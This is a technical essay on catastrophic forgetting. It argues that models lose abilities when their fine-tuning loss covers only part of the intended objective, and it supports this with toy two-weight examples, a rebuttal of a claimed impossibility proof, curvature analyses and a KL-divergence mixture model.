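# Objective mismatch as a cause of forgetting: what a model loses when its training loss covers only part of the intended target

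## The argument and the terms it needs

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network rapidly loses existing abilities as it is trained on something new. It affects both small networks that learn sums and large language models, and it is a main reason why developers cannot simply keep training a finished model. One explanation is that old abilities decay because they are missing from the loss, the measure of a model's error that training is designed to reduce. Developers want a model to do well on everything it will meet in use, but they usually compute the loss in any one round of training from only part of that.

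"Objective mismatch" is a natural name for this, but the term already has a settled use in model-based reinforcement learning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) gave the name to a different problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers in that field train a model of the world to predict what happens next and then use it to choose actions, but better predictions do not always bring better control.

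Suppose a company takes a general language model that can summarise texts and answer questions from documents, and trains it further only on customer-service dialogues. The company wants the model to handle customers well and keep its other abilities, but the loss measures only how closely the model's replies match those in the dialogues.

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*) ran a similar experiment at Dialpad, which uses language models in customer support. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, only to reply to users whose requests may call for a software tool or a follow-up question. The model's score on that task rose from 29.4 to 42.3 out of 100, but its score fell from 49.0 to 18.1 on question answering and from 38.2 to 14.4 on summarising dialogues. These scores are a crude measure because they count the words that an output shares with a reference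 answer. Some of the fall may come from answers in the wrong format, but a user who asked this model for a summary would still get a worse one than before.

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) report a similar result to Dialpad's in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared 19 models specialised for mathematics, programming or estimating nutrition with the general models they came from. Specialisation lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. One nutrition model gave an amount of carbohydrate for the input "Hello, world!". The nutrition models had been trained on English descriptions of meals. When given a description in another language and asked to answer in that language, they did so in 1.9% of cases, compared with 77.3% for their parent models.

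### Weights, losses and ways of training

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of numbers, its weights. Language models have billions of them. Training changes the weights, nearly always by some form of gradient descent: a program works out in which direction a small change of the weights would raise the loss L fastest, and then moves them a little way in the opposite direction. With θ for the weights, η for the size of the step and ∇L for the direction of fastest increase (the gradient), one step is

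θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Only L appears in the formula, so whatever L leaves out has no influence on the direction of the step.

The company in the example would probably use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers supply prompts with the outputs they want, and the loss falls as the model gives those outputs a higher probability. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The method is on-policy when the current model produces the outputs it learns from. In that case, the model answers a prompt, a person or a program scores the answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

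Both methods change a probability distribution over outputs, and the usual measure of how far one distribution p is from another distribution q is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, then with natural logarithms KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.51 and KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.37.

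The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters a good deal for forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes SFT on new data as minimising KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution of the new data and q is the model. An output that never occurs in the new data has p(y) = 0, so it contributes nothing to the divergence. On a common reading, on-policy reinforcement learning minimises KL(q ‖ p) instead, and here p is a target distribution that may include the old behaviour.

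### The argument in premises

Let the true objective be the loss the designers care about, taken over everything the model should handle, and divide it into the part that the new training data cover and the part they do not:

L_true = L_covered + L_uncovered

The training objective is L_covered alone. In continual learning, the study of networks that learn one thing after another, the true objective is usually the joint loss, the sum of the losses on old and new data. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global Continual Learning*, use the phrase "true objective" in just this way, for the average loss over all tasks so far, and they define the problem as that of minimising it with direct access only to the current task's data and whatever the system has kept in memory. The argument then runs as follows:

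1. Before the new training, the model does well on both parts, so L_uncovered is already low.
2. The new training minimises L_covered alone.
3. No term in L_covered rises when the model gets worse on the uncovered part.
4. The same weights produce the outputs on both parts, so a step that changes the model's replies to customers can also change its answers to everyone else.
5. Therefore L_uncovered can rise while L_covered falls.

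Premise 4 describes interference, which is a change in outputs on old inputs caused by weight updates made for new ones. Forgetting is the drop in performance that the user notices when further training makes the model worse at something it could do before. The definition refers to performance because a low score does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored a lost ability. Forgetting also does not have to make the model worse overall. If L_covered falls by more than L_uncovered rises, L_true has improved, and the company may accept the trade-off.

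Premises 2 and 3 are about the objective, and the sharing of weights in premise 4 is about the model. The argument needs both. A system with a separate network for each task does not forget at all, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, however narrow the loss in each round of training. One can also keep the shared weights and fix the loss instead. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four tasks in turn, beginning with intent classification, which means identifying which of 27 things a customer wants. A model trained on that task alone scored 99.5, but after the three later rounds the score was 25.9. When they trained the same model on all four tasks together, it scored 97.7, so it had room for the skill. When they reversed the order, intent classification came last and scored 98.9, while the chatbot task came first and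 dropped to 27.4. Which skill suffered depended on how long ago its loss had been dropped from training.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, suspected that it came from a network's single set of shared weights, which also lets the network generalise. Roger Ratcliff found the effect independently and suspected the same cause. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, in which they taught a network the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, and then the 17 that involve a two. Within five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%, and after fifteen trials there were none. Researchers had expected some disruption, but Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen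 called the effect catastrophic because it was much worse than forgetting in people.

Attributing forgetting to shared weights is compatible with attributing it to the objective. The two diagnoses differ in which premise they would change. Shared weights also make networks useful, so there is a practical case for looking at the loss first, even though the loss does not cause forgetting on its own.

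### Fails to protect, tends to damage, must damage

The conclusion is only that a partial loss can cause forgetting. Writers on forgetting often claim more, and they tend to conflate three claims of different strength: that the partial loss fails to protect old knowledge, that it tends to damage that knowledge, and that it must do so.

The claim about protection is hard to dispute, because it restates premises 2 and 3 and readers can check it against the formula for the loss. For the same reason, it predicts very little. If the loss does not measure summarisation, summaries could get worse, stay the same or improve.

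*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) passes from this claim to the strongest one in a single line. It writes out a gradient step on the loss of a new task B, and infers from it that the loss on the old task A becomes much larger. "The knowledge is destroyed," it adds, irreversibly unless one retrains. The inference does not go through. For a small step, the loss on A changes by approximately

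−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case the step for B lowers the loss on A as well. The damage depends on how the two tasks are related within this particular network, and the gradient step on B alone does not settle that. *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (2025) at least offers a claimed proof that optimisation must forget.

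What about the claim that a partial loss tends to do damage? There is a good reason to expect it. If the model sits at a minimum of the old loss, ∇L_A is zero and the expression above vanishes. What remains, to a close approximation, is

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where Δ is the change in the weights and H, the matrix of second derivatives, records how steeply the old loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this quantity is never negative. From the bottom of a valley every move goes up or stays level, and Lanzillotta and colleagues show that, under this approximation, a model avoids forgetting only if its weights move in directions where the old loss is flat. A gradient computed from new data alone has no special reason to point that way. This gives premise 1 more work to do than it seems to have at first: the better the model already is on the uncovered part, the less an accidental change can improve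 it.

Experiments mostly support the tendency, and the average drop of 33.2 points that Tang and colleagues measured is large. But learning a new task sometimes improves an old one, an effect called backward transfer, which van de Ven and colleagues describe as hard to achieve in deep networks. The Dialpad experiments seem to include an example. Training Qwen3.5-9B only to list action items from calls raised its meeting summary score from 52.4 to 57.1. Training it only to label the outcome of a call, which takes a few words, left it with scores below 5 on every task that required it to write. Neither loss covered meeting summaries. The difference seems to come from how similar the required outputs were, which is also how Laskar and colleagues interpret their results.

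*CapTrack* (2026) compared further training on legal material with further training on Tulu 3, a large general collection of instructions and preferences, and found that the general data did not consistently cause less forgetting. Forgetting with Tulu 3 was slightly worse in mathematics and reasoning, but milder when the wording of prompts varied. This does not refute the argument, since even a broad dataset can lack the particular things a model is about to lose, but it suggests that breadth is a poor guide to what a dataset's loss covers.

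### Indifferent and opposed objectives

Whether damage is avoidable depends on the weight settings that minimise L_covered. An objective is indifferent if some of these settings leave the uncovered part unharmed and others harm it. It is opposed if all of them harm it.

The customer-service loss looks close to indifferent, because a model could answer customers exactly as the dialogues do and everyone else as it did before without any term in the loss penalizing it. The joint training at Dialpad gives some evidence that such a model exists. Trained on all four tasks at once, Qwen3-8B scored 42.1 on chatbot responses, close to the 42.3 of a model trained only on that task, and 52.6 on summaries, well above its original 38.2. The exception was question answering, where the jointly trained model scored 39.8, below the original 49.0, but a model trained only on question answering did no better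 (39.6). The training set for that task held just 200 simulated examples, while the test used questions and answers written by experts, so the loss missed part of what the developers wanted even within a task it nominally included.

Suppose the dialogues also contain off-topic questions, about history or cooking, and the human agents always decline to answer them. The objective is now opposed, because the new data train the model to refuse the same inputs that the old model answered usefully, and no setting of the weights can satisfy both. Opposition also arises when old and new behaviour compete for a fixed total. Probabilities must sum to one, so in the model that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse, a loss computed only from new outputs is lowest when the old outputs have zero probability. A utility function that omits some attributes can have a similar effect when those attributes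 compete with the rest for resources. Even an indifferent objective would become opposed in a network too small to hold both skills, so the classification depends on both the loss and the model.

Perfectly optimising an opposed objective guarantees the harm, so the remedy is to change the loss or stop training early. When the objective is merely indifferent, the outcome depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the many solutions to a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning is biased towards those closest to the original model in KL divergence, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained by SFT. A partial objective can therefore make forgetting possible while something else determines most of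 its extent.

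## Two weights, two data points and a claimed proof that forgetting is inevitable

A model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It can forget, it can avoid forgetting, and in one case a certain amount of forgetting is the best result available. The model predicts a number from two inputs:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model's loss on a data point is the squared difference between the prediction and the target. The gradient of that loss is 2(prediction − target) times the inputs (x₁, x₂), so a weight does not change if its input is zero.

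In each example below, the starting weights fit an old data point exactly. Gradient descent then runs only on one new point until the error on that point reaches zero.

| Example | Old point and target | New point and target | Weights before and after | Old squared error after | Best weights for both points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0), target 1 | (0, 1), target 1 | (1, 0), then (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1), total error 0 |
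| Overlapping | (1, 1), target 2 | (1, 0), target 0 | (1, 1), then (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2), total error 0 |
| Conflicting | (1, 0), target 1 | (2, 0), target 0 | (1, 0), then (0, 0) | 1 | w₁ = 0.2, total error 0.8 |

The separate example meets the first three premises of the argument. The model begins with no error on the old point, the new loss is (w₂ − 1)², and that loss would not rise if the old prediction became wrong. The old prediction stays correct anyway, because the new point has a zero where the old point has a one, so training moves only w₂. The new loss does not favour weights that fit the old point, since any weights with w₂ = 1 minimise it, including (1, 1), which fits the old point, and (−5, 1), which fits it badly.

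The objective in the overlapping example also contains no term for the old point, but here the model forgets. The new loss is w₁². With a step size of 0.25, each step halves w₁, and the old prediction falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, approaching 1. The weights (0, 2) would have fitted both points, but w₂ would have had to rise from 1 to 2 to offset the fall in w₁. The new loss does not depend on w₂, so gradient descent leaves it at 1. If the old squared error were added back to the loss, gradient descent would converge to (0, 2).

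In the conflicting example, the two objectives are opposed because the new loss, 4w₁², is zero only at w₁ = 0, where the model predicts 0 for an old point whose target is 1. Training on both points would still leave an error on the old one. The joint loss, (w₁ − 1)² + 4w₁², is lowest at w₁ = 0.2, where the old error is 0.64 and the new error is 0.16. New-only training leaves an old error of 1. The true objective would also have produced 0.64 of that error, so only the remaining 0.36 comes from leaving the old point out of the loss. New-only training lowers even the joint loss, from 4 at the start to 1 at the end.

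### Ibias's theorems

Alfredo Ibias makes the much stronger claim in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* that any method which learns by adjusting weights to reduce a loss must forget when it moves on to a new problem. Ibias concludes that artificial general intelligence will need some other kind of method. The separate example is enough to settle whether such forgetting is inevitable.

Ibias defines catastrophic forgetting as any change in a system's outputs on inputs it has already learned, after training on a separate set of inputs. This definition is so broad that it counts a change in the tenth decimal place, or the correction of an old mistake, as forgetting. Proving that such changes must happen would therefore show little about how much performance a model loses, and Ibias's proof does not establish that they must happen.

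Theorem 1 states that two sets of weights, w and w′, which solve two different problems, give the same outputs on both training sets if and only if w = w′. Theorem 3, the main result, builds on this to conclude that learning a new problem changes the weights and so must also change the outputs on the old inputs. Theorem 4 adds the exception that the system does not forget if the new inputs belong to the same problem as the old ones.

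The mistake is in the proof of Theorem 1. Ibias notes that w and w′ solve different problems and infers that they produce different outputs on every possible input. But two functions are different if they disagree on even one input. In the separate example, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) solve different problems, yet both output 1 for the old point. The model has learned something new with a weight-based optimiser without forgetting anything, even by Ibias's broad definition.

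Ibias identifies a problem by its targets, and both targets in the separate example are 1, so one could call it a single problem and appeal to Theorem 4. Changing the new target to 2 removes this objection because the targets then differ. Training ends at (1, 2), and the old output is still 1. Theorem 4 also fails if equal targets are taken to mean a single problem. Suppose the old point is (1, 1) and the new point is (1, 0), both with target 1, and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5). Training on the new point ends at (1, 0.5), and the old output moves from 1 to 1.5.

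Ibias exempts lookup tables, which add an entry for each new input without changing the old ones, on the ground that they cannot generalise. This exemption does not help the theorem, because the two-weight model gives an output for every pair of inputs, including pairs it was not trained on.

The conflicting example still holds. If no weights solve both problems, solving the new one exactly must spoil the solution to the old one. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, describe this using sets. Each task has a set of weight settings that perform acceptably by a chosen criterion, and a learner avoids forgetting only if its weights always lie in the overlap of the sets for all tasks so far. If there is no overlap, the learner must perform unacceptably on at least one task. Even if there is one, the learner still has to find it,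 and Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an algorithm guaranteed to do so in general would have to solve an NP-hard problem, for which no fast general method is known. It would also need what they call a perfect memory of earlier tasks. These are worst-case results, and ordinary sequences of tasks may be far easier, but they show that forgetting can be hard to avoid even when it isn't inevitable.

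Ibias also reports an experiment with Unsupervised Cognition, a program that builds explicit representations of its inputs instead of tuning weights against a loss. It scored 95.32% on a breast cancer dataset, and that score did not change after it learned a diabetes dataset, on which it scored 69.70%. With the order reversed, the diabetes score also stayed the same. The program stored the two tasks in separate hierarchies of representations, so the result resembles training a separate network for each task. Ibias did not train a weight-based model on the same two datasets for comparison, and acknowledges that the experiment is too limited to cover all the ways two tasks' representations could overlap.

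### Why training stops short of a joint solution

Large networks are rarely like the conflicting example. They have many more weights than they need, and joint training often finds weights that work for both old and new tasks, as it mostly did for Qwen3-8B at Dialpad. Why does training on the new data alone fail to find them?

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, answer this for linear models with more weights than any one task's data can determine. Infinitely many weight settings then fit each task perfectly, and Evron and colleagues assume that at least one fits all the tasks. Gradient descent run to convergence on a new task ends at that task's solution nearest to where it started. In the overlapping example, the new task's solutions form the line w₁ = 0. The nearest point on that line to (1, 1) is (0, 1), at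 a distance of 1, whereas the joint solution (0, 2) is about 1.41 away.

Evron and colleagues show that each round of such training brings the weights closer to a joint solution, or at least no further from it. But the model can get worse at what it could already do even as its weights approach that solution. In the overlapping example, the old error rises from 0 to 1 in the same round that the distance to (0, 2) shrinks from 1.41 to 1.

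How much it forgets depends on the angle between the tasks' inputs. For two tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that a model is safe from forgetting, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the spaces that the two sets of inputs span is 0 or 90 degrees. (The conflicting example has an angle of 0 but no joint solution, so it falls outside the theorem.) After one pass through the two tasks, the worst-case damage is proportional to

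cos²θ · sin²θ

which is 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 45 degrees and 0.03 again at 80. The points (1, 1) and (1, 0) lie at 45 degrees, the worst angle there is. Tasks that use the same inputs in the same way do little harm to each other, and neither do tasks that have nothing in common. Partly related tasks do the most.

With many tasks, the average loss on the tasks seen can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, even though one setting of the weights would fit them all. Evron and colleagues show this by constructing long sequences in which each task differs only slightly from the one before, so each round of training brings the weights hardly any closer to the joint solution. Most of the tasks are close to the first and almost at right angles to the last.

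In linear models, returning to old tasks eventually eliminates forgetting. If the two-weight model alternates between the overlapping points, the error on the old point just after each round on the new one falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625, and the weights approach (0, 2). Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting goes to zero whenever a fixed set of tasks recurs in a cycle or in random order. Nearly identical tasks then recover most slowly, because each round moves the weights so little. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) trace how the guarantee for random order has improved. An earlier bound that did not depend on the number of weights fell only as k^(−1/4) after k rounds. Dereziński and Dong improved the rate to 1/k, the best possible, and Schliserman and Koren extended that result to larger step sizes. After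 10,000 rounds, the older bound has shrunk by a factor of 10 and the newer one by a factor of 10,000. Each round still uses a partial loss, but forgetting goes to zero because every part of the true objective keeps returning to training.

Spare weights can reduce forgetting even without repetition. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that a linear model trained on two tasks in sequence still has a low error on the first if it has enough weights relative to the data. The second task scrambles the inputs of the first, imitating a standard benchmark. The error probably stays low because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so most pairs of tasks are close to the separate example.

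Does any of this carry over to networks that are not linear? Only in part. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, give an example with four weights and two tasks in which joint solutions exist and training never reaches one, however often it alternates between the tasks. Their model computes

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

and has to give an output of at least 1 on each of two points, which are roughly (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Raising u₁ helps with both points, but only weakly, because the first input is so small. Raising u₂ is a quicker way to satisfy the first point, and raising v₂ a quicker way to satisfy the second, and each undoes the other. Starting from zero, training that always goes to the nearest solution changes only u₂ and v₂, and u₁ stays at zero for ever. Each task's objective is indifferent, and the harmless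 solution is permanently out of reach.

Schliserman and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for smooth networks. If the weights start close enough to a joint solution, repeated training on the separate tasks quickly converges to one. They suggest that large pretrained models may start this close, since such models often do fairly well on a new task before any training on it. That is a conjecture, and the proof also requires the tasks to recur, so it does not cover a company that fine-tunes once on customer dialogues.

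### The directions to which old knowledge is sensitive

The approximation introduced earlier, ½ΔᵀHΔ, gives a way to measure what a particular update Δ does to a network whose old loss has curvature H. For the overlapping example it is exact. The old loss there has

H = [2 2; 2 2]

and the update is Δ = (−1, 0), which gives ½ · 2 = 1, the old error in the table. An update of (−1, 1) would have given zero. The old loss is flat along that diagonal, because a fall in one weight cancels a rise in the other.

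Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, split this quantity into three factors:

increase in old loss ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · h

The length of the update is ‖Δ‖, and h is the curvature of the old loss averaged over all directions. The remaining factor, α, is the curvature along the actual update divided by that average. An update in a random direction has an α of about 1. In the two-weight examples, α is 0 for the separate points, 1 for the overlapping points and 2 for the conflicting ones. The maximum α is the number of weights, so an update to a large network can have an α far above that of a random update.

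Peng and colleagues found that updates for a new task fall disproportionately in the directions where the old loss curves most sharply. A trained network has very few such directions, so an update chosen independently of them should mostly miss them. The team trained image classifiers on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, and then on ten others. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the first update for the new classes lay in the 0.06% of directions most sensitive for the old ones. Over the first 80 steps of new training, α was on the order of 1,000. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

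Similar data might have explained the alignment, so they tried to remove the similarity. In one test, the new task used images of handwritten digits whose pixel values they had mixed by a random rotation. In another, a network went from classifying photographs to judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The alignment persisted in both tests.

They attribute this to the way a deep network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. Training on the old task, with the usual penalty on large weights, leaves each matrix with a few directions that it passes on strongly and many that it nearly cancels. The new task's gradient in any one layer passes through the matrices of the other layers, and so does the old loss's sensitivity to changes in that layer. Both therefore lie mostly in the same few directions, however different the data are.

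For networks without the non-linear steps between layers, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on α at the first step of new training. With L layers and d inputs it comes to

L · d / (2r)

where r measures how many directions the old task effectively uses, after an adjustment for depth. With a single layer, r equals d and the limit is ½, which means that nothing forces the update to do worse than chance. With two layers, images of 784 pixels and ten classes, r is at most 10 and the limit is at least 78. This may be why theory about linear regression is so much more reassuring than experience with deep networks. In a single layer the damage depends on the tasks' data. A second layer adds a tendency to hit the old task where it is most sensitive, even when the tasks have nothing to do with each other.

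The proof covers only the first step, in networks without non-linear layers, when the new data are a random rotation of the old. But the measurements on ordinary classifiers do not depend on the proof, and an intervention provides further evidence. Peng and colleagues extended a method that already removes some of the harmful part of each update so that it also addresses the part that arises when error signals travel back through the later layers. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, this reduced the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from 8.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The updates were no shorter and the old losses were no flatter than before, so the improvement came from α.

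For language models the evidence is more mixed. *MixSD* (2026) examined Qwen3 models of three sizes after fine-tuning on material such as invented facts, with about 40 saved versions of each. How far the weights had moved barely predicted how much general ability a model lost, with correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. A measure much like α did better, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, but it had a built-in advantage because the directions it counts as sensitive came from sample questions in the same five benchmarks used to measure the forgetting.

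The formula is less exact for language models than for a model with two weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its predictions with the results of fine-tuning models of 60 million weights on computer code. The formula usually overestimated the rise in the old loss. Its estimate was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, and became a looser upper bound as that rate or the amount of pretraining text increased. It is safest to treat the formula as a guide to small updates.

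If the curvature of the old loss matters, a model that starts from a flatter point should forget less, even when the new objective stays the same. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Among models that had learned the new code equally well, the loss on the original text rose by about 0.5 in those with ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 in those with sharpness-aware pretraining. For a model with a billion weights, they used the method only in a late stretch of pretraining. This model scored slightly lower than the ordinary one before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks), but it lost 31% less after training on mathematics problems. It did no better than the ordinary model after training on music.

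The fine-tuning loss left out the same things in each of these comparisons, yet the amount of forgetting differed by up to a factor of five. Watts and colleagues also rounded the weights of the billion-weight models to four bits each, which developers do to make models cheaper to run. Rounding involves no new task or training loss, but it also lowered the benchmark scores, and the drop was 40% smaller for the flatter model. Some of the forgetting in fine-tuning may therefore reflect how fragile the model's old solution was to any large change in the weights, regardless of the training objective.

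## A probability model in which the old behaviour is driven to zero

In the networks discussed so far, how much a model forgot depended on its weights and the path training took through them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) proposed a model that leaves out most of this detail and describes training by the probabilities of old and new outputs. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan then proved exact results about it. In the simplest version, giving up the old behaviour altogether minimises the new loss.

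Let p_old be the distribution of outputs that a model already produces correctly, and p_new the distribution of outputs it has yet to learn. The designers want a mixture of the two:

p = α · p_old + (1 − α) · p_new

Here α is the share of the old behaviour that should remain. The learner is a mixture of the same kind:

q = β · p_old + (1 − β) · p_new

Both parts of the learner are already correct, so training only has to find β, and the correct value is β = α. If a company wants half of its model's outputs to be general help and half to be replies to customers, α is 0.5, and the model can start with β at 0.5 as well.

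Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish two kinds of forgetting. Mass forgetting means the best β is zero, so the fully trained model never produces the old outputs. Old-component drift means training moves the parameters of the old part, so the old outputs themselves change. A model that stopped writing summaries would show mass forgetting, and one that wrote as many summaries as before but worse ones would show drift. If both parts are fixed, only mass forgetting can occur.

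### Training on new data alone

Assume first that no output belongs to both behaviours. SFT on the new data minimises KL(p_new ‖ q), a sum over the outputs that occur in the new data. For each of these, p_old(y) is zero, so q(y) = (1 − β) · p_new(y), and the ratio p_new(y)/q(y) is 1/(1 − β). The ratio is the same for every output, and the probabilities p_new(y) sum to one, which leaves

KL(p_new ‖ q) = log [1/(1 − β)]

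The slope of this loss with respect to β is 1/(1 − β), which is always positive. Any reduction in β therefore lowers the loss, and the only minimum is at β = 0. The true objective is the divergence from the full mixture:

KL(p ‖ q) = α log(α/β) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − β)]

It is zero at β = α and positive everywhere else. With α = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the two losses move in opposite directions as β falls:

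| Old share β | Training loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.087 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.614 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.761 |

The true loss grows without limit as β approaches zero. Apart from a constant that depends only on α, it splits into a covered and an uncovered part:

(1 − α) log[1/(1 − β)] + α log(1/β)

As β falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the covered part improves by 0.294 and the uncovered part worsens by 0.805.

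Here a single number sets the shares of both the old and the new outputs, so training lowers the old share by as much as it raises the new one. The training objective therefore opposes the old behaviour, whereas in the separate two-weight model, training could raise w₂ without changing w₁.

When the two behaviours share no outputs, training approaches the minimum more and more slowly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan write β as 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), which keeps it between zero and one, and let gradient descent adjust φ. In this case φ falls at a rate equal to β, which itself shrinks as the old behaviour disappears. If time is the number of steps multiplied by a small step size, β starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.1 after about 10 units, 0.01 after about 103 and 0.001 after about 1,005. A training run of finite length never reaches zero, so the damage depends on when the developers stop. But after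 10 units the company's model already gives general help only a fifth as often as it should.

### When old and new outputs overlap

Old and new behaviour usually share some outputs. For example, a polite greeting could open a customer reply or a general answer. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that even with this overlap, the loss on new data rises strictly with β whenever the two distributions differ, so β = 0 is still the only minimum. At β = 0 the model matches the new data exactly and the loss is zero. Any other β gives a different distribution and so a positive loss. The loss is also convex in β, so it keeps rising as β increases.

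Their formula for the gradient shows how the decline happens:

slope of the loss in φ = β − average old responsibility of the new data

The old responsibility of an output is the probability that it came from the old part of the mixture, given the model's current β. Its average is exactly β over the model's own outputs but lower over new data, because outputs typical of the old part are rarer there. The slope of the loss with respect to β is therefore positive, and gradient descent keeps lowering β as long as it is above zero.

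The two coins used earlier to illustrate the KL divergence can represent the two behaviours. The old behaviour is a fair coin, the new behaviour is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and β is 0.5. The old responsibility is 0.36 for heads and 0.83 for tails. Since 90% of the new data are heads, the average is 0.40, and the slope is about 0.10. If the two behaviours had no outputs in common, the average would be zero and the slope 0.5, so overlap slows the loss of the old share but does not stop it.

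For clearly different behaviours it hardly even slows it. When both parts are bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of equal width with centres δ standard deviations apart, the average old responsibility of the new data is at most

½ √(β/(1 − β)) · e^(−δ²/8)

At β = 0.5 this is 0.07 for a separation of 4, and 0.006 for a separation of 6.

The result also holds for more than two behaviours. If a model divides its outputs among four in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the new data contain only the first two in their existing proportions, the training loss is lowest when the shares are 57, 43, 0 and 0%.

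### The direction of the divergence and the contents of the target

The divergence that SFT minimises, KL(target ‖ model), is the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ target), is the one associated with on-policy reinforcement learning. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the reverse divergence from the full mixture p has its minimum at the right answer, β = α. For separate outputs it is

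KL(q ‖ p) = β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

They also study drift by letting training move the centres of the two bell curves. If the old centre is already correct, only misassignment can move it. Misassignment happens when outputs of the old part look, under the learner's mixture or the target's, as if they came from the new part. Its probability shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old centre and the relevant new one. That factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8, so an old behaviour very unlike the new one barely moves. A learner that starts close to the right answer also converges exponentially fast, but the proof does not cover one that starts far away.

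It would be easy to conclude that reverse KL protects old behaviour and forward KL destroys it. But the two objectives in this comparison have different targets. The SFT target is p_new, whereas the reverse-KL target is p, which already contains the old behaviour in the right proportion, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan state. Separating the target from the direction of the divergence gives four cases:

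| Target | Best β under forward KL | Best β under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour only | 0 | 0 |
| Old and new, with a share α of old | α | α |

If the target is the new behaviour alone and the two behaviours share no outputs, the reverse KL is infinite for every β above zero, because the model would sometimes produce outputs that have zero probability under the target. If the outputs overlap, the best β is still zero, by a more general theorem in the appendix to their paper. Forward KL with the full target is the true loss from the first table. The old share therefore depends on whether the target includes the old behaviour, not on the direction of the KL.

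When the target includes both behaviours, forward KL penalises losing the old one more heavily than reverse KL does. As β goes to zero with α = 0.5, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.693. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, gives the general reason. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the target contains, but the same omission adds nothing to the reverse-KL sum. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one might therefore naively expect SFT to forget less than reinforcement learning. That expectation assumes a target with both behaviours in it, which SFT on new data alone does not have.

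Where would a reinforcement-learning target get the old behaviour from? The usual objective is the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the model as it was before training. Its best solution is the reference distribution multiplied by e^(r/τ) and rescaled, where r is the reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan obtain the mixture p by choosing the reward τ log(p/reference), which is positive for exactly those outputs that the reference model produces too rarely. Nobody designs an ordinary reward that way. Suppose the reference model divides its outputs equally, new outputs earn a reward of 1 and old ones earn nothing. The best old share is then

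1/(1 + e^(1/τ))

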